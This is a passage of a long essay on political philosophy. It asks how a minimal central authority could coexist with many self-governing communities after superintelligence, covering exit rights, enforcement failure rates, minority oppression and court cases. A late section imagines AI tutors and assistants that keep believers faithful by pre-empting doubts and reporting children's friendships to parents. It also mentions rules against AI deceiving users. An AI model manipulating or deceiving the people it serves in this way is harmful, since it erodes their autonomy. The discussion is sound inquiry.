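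One escape is for people to become less nosy. Sen suggested that liberty might depend more on people having values that respect one another's choices than on any rule for combining their preferences. Alexander hopes for something similar when he imagines Christians and atheists who are both proud of the Archipelago. This solution is attractive but fragile. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of Sen's paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. It also finds that restricting preferences is not an easy way out of that version. That makes sense, because if a community's freedom depends on its neighbours staying tolerant, they still have the power to interfere with it.

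The centre could instead give up the Pareto principle and disregard even a unanimous wish if it rests on meddling. Nozick made a similar argument in his reply to Sen, where he said that rights limit the options society may choose from and don't rank outcomes. This suits a minimal centre, which doesn't need to rank every possible world and only has to stop the order from raiding the port's theatre. The drawback is that the two communities sometimes end up with an outcome they both like less than an available alternative.

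The two communities could also make a deal. In the example, the order doesn't need the port's promise if it chooses first. It knows that the company will go to the port if it refuses, so it hosts the play. A deal is necessary when each community has its own offensive practice. Suppose both would accept a trade in which the port closes its casino and the order stops flogging novices. Each would do best if the other complied while it cheated, so they need an enforcer, who has to look inside both the casino and the monastery. Deals also reward bad behaviour, because a community could take up a practice just to win concessions from its neighbours for giving it up. Economists argued over such replies for decades. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) follows the debate to 1996, when James Buchanan and Dennis Mueller were still disputing Sen's account of liberty and Sen was still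 answering.

### Who defines torture and slavery

A centre that ignores nosy preferences must still stop torture, because the victim has a claim against it even if the neighbours don't mind. Somebody therefore has to decide who can be a victim and what treatment makes them one.

*AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance accepts that a superintelligence might need to do serious thinking to work out exactly what the bans cover. It would have to establish what makes an experience bad, and whether a terrible experience is acceptable if a very good life depends on it. The definition of slavery is also disputed. Conscripts and prisoners do forced labour in many countries that ban slavery, and a monk may vow lifelong obedience. What counts as slavery is even less clear for created minds, because their makers choose their desires.

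Wei Dai asked the authors why they would stop there. He argued that an AI with enough philosophical skill to define torture could probably solve most other important philosophical problems with a little more time. Before negotiating the treaty on space, the delegates could ask their AIs what an ideal civilisation would look like. He also saw no explanation of how the AIs had become so good at philosophy. The authors seemed to assume that this skill comes automatically with superintelligence, which he doubts.

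One co-author largely agreed. He replied that the AIs might well be able to solve nearly everything, and that using them to do so is basically the right approach. The scenario was meant to show concretely what the answers might look like, so it doesn't simply have humanity hand the problem to its AIs. On the second point, he conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished he and his co-authors had thought about it more carefully. The scenario relies largely on many people working for many years with AIs of roughly human ability, and he hopes they make progress.

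This reply makes the bans look more like placeholders than a finished code. There is still a reason to define torture before settling the rest of ethics. People who disagree about the ideal civilisation can agree that nobody should burn prisoners, just as a doctor can recognise agony without a theory of the good life. The centre could begin with such clear cases. This approach is much weaker for digital minds, which might be the most numerous victims, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a computation is in agony.

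Dai's doubt about philosophical skill is harder to answer. If nobody can check whether an AI's definition of suffering is correct, whoever controls that definition decides what the code covers. They could leave victims unprotected by defining suffering too narrowly, or outlaw a religious fast or a marathon by defining it too broadly. Even with correct definitions, the code would have gaps. Other readers of *AI 2040* objected that bans on slavery and torture are nowhere near enough, and a defender of the scenario conceded that a ban on brainwashing would be even harder to define.

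### How many failures the centre can afford

Suppose the world has 1,000 communities, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody in a given community tries to build a weapon that would kill everyone. Over 100 years, the expected number of attempts is 1,000 × 0.001 × 100, or 100. If the centre misses a fraction *m* of them, and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰.

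| Attempts the centre stops | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

To keep the total risk near 1 per cent, the centre can miss only about one attempt in 10,000. These inputs are invented, and a visible enforcer might deter many attempts, but the acceptable miss rate falls quickly as the number of communities grows. With a million communities, the centre could miss only one in 10 million. With a million billion star systems, the fewest Forethought envisages, it could miss only one in 10 quadrillion, which helps explain why Forethought asks for "100% reliability".

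The other prohibitions don't need such a high standard. If the centre stops 99 of 100 attempts at torture, one person suffers horribly, but the world survives and the centre can try to do better. Forethought similarly suggests that the code could set a different level of checking for each rule. Little is lost if a few people avoid their galactic taxes, but checks against anything that could destroy the universe must be extremely robust. A single standard would be too lax for plagues or far too intrusive for everything else.

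Several layers of defence can help. The centre might both control dangerous materials and inspect laboratories. If each check independently misses one attempt in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000. But their failures may coincide, for instance when a community's own government helps to hide the work. If just one attempt in 1,000 uses a method that neither check can detect, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Once a method has worked, other people can copy it.

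A more sensitive alarm also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Over the century, the centre watches 1,000 communities, for a total of 100,000 community-years. If it wrongly suspects a community in 1 per cent of those years, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, compared with 100 real attempts. Roughly ten in every eleven alarms would then be false. This might be tolerable if an alarm led only to an inspection, but if it led to an air strike, the centre would attack innocent communities about ten times a year.

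## The right to leave a community

People whose community mistreats them usually know it long before an inspector does. If they can leave, the centre only has to protect their ability to leave, and doesn't have to find them or rule on whether their community's customs are just. Most of these designs rely on an exit right because it spares the centre a great deal of surveillance and many false alarms.

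The right to leave is supposed to let people escape. It may also protect people who never use it, because rulers who could lose their subjects have a reason to treat them well. It can do the first without the second. A ruler who is glad to see his critics go will let them leave and treat everyone else as badly as before.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguishes two responses to a firm, organisation or country that is getting worse. People can leave, which he calls *exit*, or stay and complain, vote or protest, which he calls *voice*. Those who feel loyal to a group are more likely to choose voice.

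Hirschman worried that easy exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality tend to move their children first, and they would also have complained most effectively. If losing them does the school little harm, it has little reason to improve and fewer people pressing it to.

Suppose 520 of a community's 1,000 voters want to abolish flogging, enough to win a vote. If the 60 most committed reformers leave first, only 460 of the remaining 940 voters support the change, and it fails. Leaving benefits the 60 but makes everyone still liable to flogging worse off.

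Rulers can exploit this. Hirschman suggests that letting a talented few rise out of a lower class can make the upper class's domination more secure than rigid separation would. His example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, where upper-class families adopted promising children from lower classes.

But the effect depends on who leaves. In *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, Magness asks what would have happened in the segregated American South if vouchers had drawn the most racist parents out of the public schools. In the flogging example, if only 480 voters wanted reform and 60 of the 520 opponents left, the reformers would win 480 to 460.

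Some evidence suggests that losing the voices of people who leave can affect a place's politics for generations. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice* finds that places with higher emigration in those years tended to have a larger Nazi vote generations later. The association is modest, with each standard deviation of emigration corresponding to 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations of the vote. The study finds no such effect for earlier and later waves, when people left mainly for economic reasons. But much else happened in the intervening eight decades, and the places that lost the most liberals may have differed in other ways too.

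### Tiebout's market in communities

The economist Charles Tiebout gives the more hopeful account in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). If a government asks people how much they want of a public good such as policing and taxes them accordingly, they will understate their wishes and hope that others pay. Tiebout's answer to this problem was that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. A family that values schools moves to a town with good schools and high taxes, and a golfer moves to a town with a municipal course.

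*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) describes how competition for residents would drive out local governments that waste money or enrich themselves, as it drives out inefficient firms, and how new towns would form to attract people whose tastes no existing town serves.

Tiebout made seven assumptions, and a world of communities under a centre would meet some of them much better than others.

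| Tiebout's assumption | A world of communities under a centre |
|---|---|
| People move freely to wherever suits their fixed preferences | The centre can pay the fare, but leavers still lose homes and friends, and communities shape what their children prefer |
| People know how communities differ | Partly true, if lessons and news from outside reach everyone |
| There are many communities | Likely, though few may suit any one person |
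| Nobody's choice depends on finding work | False today, but possible in a highly automated economy |
| Nothing one community does affects another | False, and one of the main reasons for having a centre |
| Each community has a best size | Roughly true where land or housing is limited |
| Communities below that size recruit, and full ones try not to grow | True only if newcomers are worth having |

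Tiebout illustrates a community's best size with a seaside town. Its 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and the town has 600, so it can't double its population. Once it is full, anyone else who wants to live there must accept the nearest substitute. The loss is small if another town has a similar beach, but it could be very large for a member of a small religious sect whose only congenial community is full.

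Tiebout conceded that his first two assumptions are unrealistic, since real people have neither perfect knowledge nor perfect mobility. If lifeguards win a pay rise and taxes go up in every town with a beach, residents who don't care about beaches will leave only if they would save more in tax than the move costs. Tiebout therefore treats the cost of moving as the cost of registering a demand, and the higher that cost, the worse the result.

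A more basic difference is that Tiebout's towns sit under a national government, so they can't stop residents from leaving. Tiebout took this freedom to leave for granted, but in these designs the centre would have to protect it.

### How much people will put up with before they move

People are reluctant to move even when transport is cheap. John Kennan and James Walker (2011) fitted a model to the moves that young white American men with a high-school education made between states. They estimated that being sent to an arbitrary state at an arbitrary time would be as bad for an average mover as losing about $312,000. Most of that figure is the value people place on staying where they are, and very little is the expense of transport. The figure measures reluctance to go just anywhere. Men who actually move usually have a special reason, which can make the move well worth it.

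This reluctance weakens Nozick's bidding argument in practice. If a woman would lose $300,000 by leaving and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a ruler could take $15,000 a year from her indefinitely before she would gain by leaving. People fleeing a tyrant are not in the same position as men looking for better jobs, so this is not a forecast. But it suggests that competition will correct gross abuse more reliably than moderate exploitation.

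The right to leave might restrain a government even if only some residents are ready to move. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* points out that a minority of well-informed shoppers can keep a shop's prices down for everyone. Using a survey of more than 500 households, it presents evidence that informed citizens may have a similar effect on local government. The analogy works when the government must treat everyone alike. A shop can't easily tell which customers have compared prices, but a government can often tell who might leave. It could cut taxes for investors and raise them for farmers, who can't move their land.

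Americans' moves are a weak guide to how people would sort themselves among very different communities. Kennan and Walker found that expected income substantially influences where people move. Quigley, in *The Case for Place-Based Liberalism*, notes that wealthy people cluster in California and New York City despite some of the country's highest taxes, though he also thinks that progressives and conservatives increasingly sort themselves by state. Local governments collected only 15 per cent of American taxes in 2021, so moving to another town changes rather little about how one is governed. People might move for political reasons more often if neighbouring towns had different religions and criminal codes.

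### Why East Germany closed its border

Around 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*. The country had about 18 million inhabitants. Those who left were disproportionately young, and many had worked in industry, so the state struggled to replace them. In 1953, West Germany counted 331,390 arrivals, according to *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)* in the same collection. East Germany counted 270,440 departures and about 32,000 people moving the other way.

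Exit was therefore hurting East Germany's rulers, as the theory of discipline requires. They responded by building the Berlin Wall rather than by making the country a better place to live. Estimates of deaths at the Wall are below 200, with around 1,100 more at the rest of the inner-German border, though German History in Documents and Images cautions that the totals depend on whom one counts.

Hirschman's warning that exit weakens voice applies best to places where complaining is safe. If it applied equally under dictatorships, sealing the border should have strengthened voice, since the discontented had to stay. But Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, argue that the ban on leaving was essential to suppressing opposition at home. A dictator can punish protesters much more freely when they cannot leave. Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*,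 adds that leaving is often the only collective action ordinary people can take under such a regime.

By the 1980s, East Germany's rulers were using emigration as a safety valve, letting unwanted critics go while keeping everyone else in. But in 1989 a new exodus and mass demonstrations together brought the regime down. Hirschman (1993) returned to his theory to explain how exit (leaving) and voice (protest) had worked together, because people had previously experienced them mainly as alternatives.

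A ruler who is losing people can always try to lock them in, so the threat of people leaving restrains him only if somebody he can't overrule keeps the border open. Unlike most people who flee a government, East Germans also had a country next door where people spoke their language and the government treated them as citizens when they arrived.

### What a leaver may take with her

A free ticket out of a community is of limited use to someone who arrives elsewhere with nothing. The Hutterites, a Christian group in Canada and the United States, own their goods in common. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had adopted the beliefs of another church. The expelled members sued for a share of the assets they had helped to build up, but the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970).

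A later tax ruling, published by Canada's Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs, quotes the majority's reasoning that the colony was "merely an arm of the church" and not a partnership, so no member had a right to its profits. One judge, Louis-Philippe Pigeon, dissented because he thought that freedom of religion had to include the freedom to change one's religion, and that the colony's rules made this practically impossible for people born there.

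Longhofer reports in *All Things in Common* that a Hutterite colony's articles give the congregation permanent ownership of all property, however it was acquired. When a colony tells a husband or wife to leave, the marriage vows require the spouse and children to stay. A Hutterite who leaves may therefore lose their home, livelihood and family at once.

The colony has a case too, because adult members promised their goods to the church when they were baptised, and the farm might not survive if it had to pay every leaver a share. Suppose 100 people own a colony worth $10 million, and 30 of them leave with $100,000 each. If land and machinery sold in a hurry fetch 60 per cent of their value, the colony must sell $5 million worth to raise the $3 million. The 70 who remain have about $71,000 each. Anyone who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first, as in a bank run.

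Hutterite history suggests that the danger is real. About half of the settlers who came to Dakota from 1874 lived in colonies and half on private homesteads. Neighbouring Mennonite communities soon absorbed the homesteaders, while the colonies multiplied to 356, with nearly 35,000 people, by the time Longhofer wrote. The homesteaders may already have been less committed to communal life, so private property was perhaps only part of the reason they were absorbed.

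A compromise is to pay leavers in instalments, or to give them a fixed sum for each year they worked but no claim on the land. The centre could pay instead. Quigley proposes welfare benefits that people can take anywhere, as cash or as services that meet one national standard. Poor people could then move almost as easily as rich ones. But if the centre pays for everything, a community can drive out people it dislikes at no expense to itself. A community that has to pay leavers has a reason to treat its members well, but also a reason to stop them from leaving.

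The rule on property affects members' freedom to speak as well as their freedom to leave, because someone who can lose everything through expulsion will hesitate to criticise the elders. It also isn't always clear whether a member left or was expelled. Hutterites punish offenders by shunning them, and someone who won't accept the punishment counts as having removed himself from the church, according to a 1992 judgment reproduced in the Cult Education Institute's *Judgement of the Supreme Court of Canada*.

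That case began when the Lakeside Colony asked the courts to remove members who refused to leave. The Supreme Court found that the colony hadn't given its leading dissident proper notice. In 2018 the same court held that judges have no jurisdiction over the procedural fairness of religious groups (Macnab, 2018, *SCC says courts can't decide procedural fairness of religious organizations*). In 2021 it explained that members are more likely to have intended a legally binding relationship where property or jobs are at stake (The Canadian Press, 2021).

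A minimal centre could similarly let a congregation decide who is a true believer, but hear a case when an expelled member would lose her house.

### Who has to let her in

In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian to discuss Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost none of the countries offered to take more. The German government was still pushing Jews to emigrate at the time, but many who were free to leave had nowhere to go.

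A right to leave therefore works only if someone has a duty to admit those who leave. Giving every community that duty would destroy many of them. A strict religious town of 5,000 adults would lose control of its own laws if 5,001 unbelievers moved in and could vote. Tiebout's model also needs exclusion, since full towns must have a way to stop growing. The methods he mentions, zoning and quiet agreements among estate agents, often kept out black families in the United States in 1956.

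Alexander's open capital has the whole duty of taking in people who leave their communities. Besides housing refugees, it limits how badly a community can treat its members before they leave. If no other community will take a woman, the capital is her best alternative. Suppose life there is worth 60 units to her and moving would lose her 20. She will leave if her community offers her less than 40. The centre could therefore raise standards everywhere by making the capital more pleasant, without passing laws about how communities treat their members.

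Free travel to the capital would put no pressure on the communities if the capital were an overcrowded camp, but a rich and lively one might draw away their young people. Running the capital would also make the centre an ordinary government, with schools, courts and housing. The LessWrong user EverythingWrongWithSSC suspects that the capital would end up making all the real decisions.

The centre could instead divide the duty among the communities. Each might have to accept a few leavers a year or pay another community to take them, and communities could pick the newcomers who would fit in best. The capital would still have to take the people no community picked.

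Groups could also start again somewhere empty, as the colonists do in Alexander's story. Hirschman describes how the American frontier long served as such an outlet, at least in the national imagination. He cites the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who observed that once the free land ran out, people turned to primaries, referendums and socialism, which are forms of what Hirschman calls voice. Space would take a long time to fill, but only groups that could afford to settle it would have this way out.

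### Whether free exit would dissolve communities or change nothing

EverythingWrongWithSSC also argues that communities with free exit would split until each contained one or two people, because anyone facing a punishment or losing an argument would found a new island. The critic also thinks people would put up with oppression in large communities because they need the goods that only large communities produce. Both forces exist, and they work against each other. The Hutterite colonies haven't split up this way, although Canadian law lets anybody leave. Their members' attachment to the faith must explain part of this, and what they would lose by leaving probably explains some of the rest.

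The blogger srconstantin explains more fully why people stay in large groups. A common language, large cities and shared technical standards become more useful to each person as more people use them, so a splinter group may be free but "poor, provincial, and vulnerable". Leaving is easy if you don't need a big institution or have another one to join. This is a good objection to a world of isolated communities, but it is weaker if a centre keeps some standards common to all, because someone who changes community can then keep her telephone network, money and professional qualifications. Srconstantin describes empires in a similar way, with many small exits inside them but great difficulty in leaving the empire itself. Nobody could leave the centre, so the threat of exit would not restrain it.

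Family ties are harder to protect. Hirschman writes that emigrants usually give up a great deal by severing ties, and then feel compelled to love their new country because they gave up so much for it. The centre can punish a community that threatens a leaver's relatives and guarantee her a way to send them letters, but it can't make them answer. Relatives who shun her are using the same freedom of association that let her leave. None of these measures help people who can't choose to leave, such as small children.

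### What cheap AI labour and virtual communities would change

AI could remove many of the practical obstacles to leaving. It could translate, compare the laws of a thousand communities, and help newcomers deal with an unfamiliar bureaucracy. If machines built houses and staffed clinics cheaply, small communities could offer services that only cities can offer now, which would give people more places to go. Tiebout assumed in 1956 that everybody lived on dividends and never had to look for work. That looked unrealistic then, but an automated economy might come close to it.

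The freedom to leave would then depend on who paid the dividend. A nurse who emigrates today takes her skills with her and can earn a living elsewhere. If machines do the nursing and she lives on a share of her community's output, she may lose her whole income by leaving, as a Hutterite does on leaving a colony. To be able to leave, she would need an income from the centre or capital of her own.

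Virtual communities would reduce other obstacles to leaving. People could join one without selling a house or moving away from a parent, and could try out a new way of life before committing to it. Srconstantin thinks exit becomes much easier where technology can replace an institution, as online courses might replace a university. But members would still be physically subject to the local police, so an online community could give a lonely atheist in a religious state some friends but couldn't get her out of prison.

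Family ties, scarce land and the need for permission to enter another community would remain. Permission might even become harder to get. Communities often welcome immigrants because they want workers, and fewer will welcome them if robots do the work.

The same change would make the threat of people leaving less effective at restraining rulers. East Germany's government built a wall because it couldn't run its factories without the people who were leaving. A government with automated factories could let its discontented citizens go, and even pay their fares, and it would have no economic reason to treat the rest any better.

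## Oppression of people who cannot leave

A right to leave is no use to a seven-year-old, or to a woman who has never learned that she could live anywhere else. A centre that polices only the relations between communities does nothing for such people. It may protect the rulers who mistreat them, because it stops outsiders from intervening. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, largely for its own security, and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. A centre that enforced a flat ban on invasion would have had to defend the Khmer Rouge against Vietnam. Rulers under its protection would also need no army against their neighbours, and could spend the money on controlling their subjects.

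Political philosophers have debated a milder version of this problem since the early 1990s. They ask what a liberal state owes to women, children and dissenters inside religious and ethnic minorities that it otherwise leaves alone.

### Kukathas against intervention, and Okin's reply

Kukathas gives the centre very little role in preventing such oppression. Norton notes that most liberals regard free association and exit as necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking them sufficient as well. In his essay *Cultural Toleration* (1997), he openly accepted that some communities would leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages, deny their members ordinary medical care and inflict cruel punishments.

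He accepts this mainly because he distrusts whoever would intervene. A state with the power to correct every community can also impose its own mistakes on all of them. Suppose each of 1,000 communities has a 10 per cent chance of being oppressive, and a centre strong enough to reform them all has a 10 per cent chance of becoming oppressive itself. The average number of oppressive communities is 100 in either case, but people can move to one of the roughly 900 others if there is no strong centre. If there is one, they face a one-in-ten chance of having nowhere to go.

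Kukathas also denies that having a lot to lose by leaving makes a person unfree. A woman who would lose her family by leaving faces a terrible choice, but on his account she is free to leave as long as nobody stops her.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, so they can't easily earn a living outside. Families marry them off early, sometimes without their consent. They also grow up hearing that a good woman obeys, and leaving may never occur to them as a real choice.

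If Okin is right, the 900 decent communities in the example help only the people who can reach them. Exit could even make things worse for people who can't leave. If men can leave and women can't, leaders have a reason to keep the men content at the women's expense. Okin had argued similarly in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that the spouse who can more easily leave a marriage has more say at home. She also objects that many women don't want to leave, but want to be treated fairly while keeping their religion and relatives.

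This is a good argument against relying on exit alone, but it doesn't show that outsiders would intervene well. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them and partly to show white boys how to treat them. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination. Parekh reads Okin as wanting minorities to correct inequality between the sexes in their own communities before they receive any group rights. He calls this impractical and dangerous, since nobody can measure such inequality beyond a certain point.

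An inspector from the centre could misread a headscarf in the same way, and she would have the power to act on her mistake. But nobody needs fine measurements to see that it is wrong for a family to force a twelve-year-old to marry. Parekh's objection applies to a centre that tries to enforce equality within communities, and much less to one that bans a few gross abuses.

### Which internal rules to overrule

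In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka tries to draw the line by asking whom a rule is aimed at. He defends *external protections*, which shield a group from the larger society's decisions, for example by stopping outsiders from buying up its land. He rejects *internal restrictions*, which limit the basic liberties of the group's own members, for example by punishing anyone who changes religion.

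Many rules protect a community from outsiders and also restrict its own members. Kymlicka acknowledges that if a tribe's land can't pass to outsiders, a member can't use her plot as security for a loan from an outside bank. The legal scholar Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, thinks the problem is more fundamental, because protections against outsiders also bind insiders. For example, a rule that bases membership on descent keeps outsiders out, but it also penalises a member who marries one.

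Kymlicka treats whether a restriction is unjust and who may stop it as separate questions. He would not let a state force liberal rules on a self-governing national minority, any more than on a foreign country, except in cases such as slavery, genocide or mass torture. He would prefer international tribunals that the minority accepts. So although he cares far more than Kukathas about members' liberty, he arrives at something close to the short codes that *AI 2040* and Forethought propose.

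In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), the philosopher Leslie Green argues that if we protect minorities because a majority can outvote and overpower them, we should also protect dissenters within those minorities. A dissenter's own elders can outvote and overpower her, however little power they have against the state. Green warns that a society that protects the group but not its dissenters risks becoming "a mosaic of tyrannies; colourful, perhaps, but hardly free".

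Green's argument is hard to reject in principle but hard to limit in practice, because every internal minority has dissenters of its own, down to a minority of one person. Taken to its conclusion, the argument gives everyone a full set of individual rights against every community and makes the centre a constitutional court for the world.

The political theorist Brian Barry would have welcomed equal rights for everybody, at least within a single state. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he argues that a law with a good enough purpose should normally bind everyone, and that a law whose purpose doesn't justify overriding a group's customs perhaps shouldn't bind anyone. If cruelty to animals justifies banning a method of slaughter, the ban should cover religious butchers too. Barry would still let illiberal groups exist, and adults may join an authoritarian church if they can leave it without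 excessive hardship.

His objection to exemptions suits a minimal centre, because a ban on plague weapons is useless if one sect is exempt. But the objection only supports applying the centre's rules evenly. It doesn't help decide how many rules the centre should have when communities make most of their own laws.

### Shared authority over one person

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar objects that both exit and intervention make a woman choose between her culture and her rights. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she proposes splitting authority over each disputed area, so that neither the state nor the community controls all of it. A religious court might decide who is validly married, while the state decides who gets the house and the children after a divorce. If one authority persistently fails a woman, she can take that part of her case to the other. She can reject a single rule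 without leaving her community, and both authorities have a reason to treat her well.

The parts are hard to keep separate because they affect each other. Under traditional Jewish law, a wife cannot remarry until her husband gives her a bill of divorce, and some husbands demand money or custody in return. A state court may award her the house, but her husband can then refuse the divorce until she gives it back. To enforce its own decision, the state then has to interfere in the religious part. Shachar's scheme would also require the centre to run or supervise family courts in every community, which is far more than a night-watchman state does.

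Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that exit and intervention look like the only choices because scholars have overlooked the state's part in making women and girls vulnerable. The Hutterite case may be an example, since Canadian courts enforced a colony's rule, rather than staying out of the dispute, when they upheld its claim to everything its expelled members had helped to build. A centre could decline to return runaways or to enforce contracts that forfeit a leaver's property. This would require no extra powers, but it would achieve little against a community with its own police.

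### Amish children and the last years of school

Courts have had to rule on how much a community may decide for itself. *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved three Amish fathers who had refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school. The Amish farm and live apart from modern society. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, and a county court fined each father $5.

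The families accepted eight years of basic schooling so that their children could read the Bible and deal with outsiders, but they believed high school would endanger their children's salvation. An expert on Amish society testified that compulsory high school attendance would eventually destroy the community. Wisconsin replied that some children would leave the faith and be ill-equipped for life outside. The Court called this "highly speculative", since nobody had produced evidence about people who left, and it expected that employers would value Amish habits of hard work.

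The Court ruled for the parents, stressing that only one or two years of school were at stake and that probably few other religious groups could make such a convincing case. The state could still require the first eight grades and set reasonable standards for the farm and household training that replaced high school.

The Court based its decision on the parents' religious freedom because they were the ones facing punishment. It left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school and her parents refused. Only one of the three children, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she gave her religion as her only reason for not attending. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked the other two for their views. He wrote that children "themselves have constitutionally protectible interests" (quoted in Foster 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*).

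Justice Byron White joined the majority but said he would have seen the case very differently if the families had refused all schooling. He also pointed out that many Amish children leave the faith as adults (Morgan 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*). This weakens the majority's claim that concern for leavers was speculative, but it also suggests that having only eight years of school did not prevent them from leaving. *Yoder* is therefore a fairly good precedent for a light education rule but a poor one for letting communities control everything a child learns.

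### A mother who wanted to stay

Six years later, in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who did not want to leave her community. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a small Native American tribe in New Mexico, and in 1941 she married a Navajo man. A rule that the Pueblo had passed in 1939 gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. The Martinez children grew up on the reservation and took part in tribal life, yet they couldn't vote in tribal elections, inherit their mother's home, or claim a right to remain on the reservation after her death.

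The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of tribal laws. But the only remedy it expressly provides is *habeas corpus*, a procedure in which a judge decides whether a prisoner is being held lawfully. The Court held that Martinez couldn't sue the tribe or its governor in federal court, so it never decided whether the rule was fair. It reasoned that outside judges might misunderstand tribal customs, that lawsuits would be expensive for poor tribes, and that Congress had deliberately rejected broader review. Congress could still allow such suits later.

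White dissented because the Pueblo's council both made the laws and judged complaints about them. Martinez had a legal right, but the council she accused of violating it would hear her case. Zucker's point about the state applies here too, because the federal government had approved the tribal constitution that gave the council both powers.

*Habeas corpus* is close to what a minimal centre would offer. It lets a judge free a prisoner who wants to leave, but not help someone who wants to stay on fairer terms. Nobody was detaining Martinez, and if her family had left, they would have lost the home she was trying to keep. A court of judges from several communities might have eased both the tribe's fear of ignorant outsiders and White's fear of a council judging itself. But it would still have overruled a community on who belongs to it, which many communities consider their most important decision.

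### Minds made to stay

In his thought experiment, Nozick had to stipulate that nobody could imagine slaves who most wanted to be slaves. If digital minds can be conscious, a community with advanced AI might be able to create millions of them whose deepest wish was to serve its founders. Even if the centre kept an embassy nearby to help people leave, these minds might never use it.

Philosophers disagree about whether such minds would be wronged. Steve Petersen argues in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that making a robot that truly enjoys serving people need not wrong it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that a mind with human-level moral status should have a proper sense of its own worth and be free to explore values its maker did not choose.

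The centre has a practical reason to side with Schwitzgebel and Garza even if Petersen is sometimes right. When an adult stays in a monastery, that is some evidence that life there is tolerable, because she might have left if it were not. If a mind would stay however badly its owner treated it, its staying provides no such evidence. The centre would have to examine the mind's design or measure its suffering directly, and nobody yet knows how to do either.

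Human parents also try to raise children who will want to stay, and nobody calls this slavery. The main difference is that parents often fail. A rule could require builders to leave every mind able to reconsider its aims, but it would be hard to distinguish a mind that can reconsider but never does from one that can't. An examiner could mistreat copies of a mind to see whether any objected, but this would be cruel if the copies were conscious.

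### AI that keeps people faithful

A community could also use AI to keep its existing members. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, Wei Dai asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to their religion. He thinks this could spread without a far-sighted plan, because among billions of believers somebody will try it, and others will copy them to show that they are just as devout. Once most of a congregation has done so, anyone who declines will look like a doubter, so it will be hard to refuse even though it is voluntary.

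An adult who asks for such help is doing something like taking a vow, but a parent who gives the same instruction about a child is making that vow for someone else. The child's AI tutor could teach her mathematics very well, answer every doubt before it grew, and warn her parents about her friends. It could also remove much of the material disadvantage of isolation, since the community would no longer need to send young people out for training or work.

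One reply in that discussion was that beliefs drift anyway, so it would be surprising if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, let alone a billion. History supports this, but until now every community has had to pass its beliefs to a new generation that might change them. AI could help communities pass on their beliefs more accurately, and longer lives could mean they need to do so less often.

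Suppose a creed has a 1 per cent chance of loosening in each 30-year generation. The chance that it survives 3,000 years unchanged is about 37 per cent. If AI cuts the risk of loosening to 0.01 per cent per generation, the chance of survival rises to 99 per cent. Over three million years, even at that lower risk, the chance of survival is less than 0.01 per cent. So the creed may well loosen eventually, as long as AI doesn't reduce the chance of change to zero, but a hundred thousand generations could live under it first.

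A more promising suggestion was a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. The centre could let anyone cancel such an instruction privately, and make instructions lapse every few years unless the person renews them after talking to an AI that the community doesn't control. This would help people who had joined in under pressure, but it would do less for those whose AI had already kept every doubt out of their minds, because they would renew.

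Governments or AI companies could instead forbid AI assistants from deceiving their users or hiding evidence from them. That might work while a few companies supply most AI systems. It would stop working once a community could build its own, unless the centre inspected those systems as well.

### An autocracy's permanent share

A bargain between great powers could give whole populations rulers they can't escape. Some readers of *AI 2040* worry about a deal in which China helps manage the arrival of superintelligence and in return receives a fixed share of the universe, perhaps proportional to its population, to use as it likes. If its government remained a dictatorship, one ruler might eventually have arbitrary power over 10⁵² people, by one rough guess. None of them would have agreed to be ruled this way, even if their lives were worth living.

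The treaty would protect such a ruler from invasion, and obedient AI officials would protect him from mutiny. If he also stopped ageing, there would be no succession crisis either.

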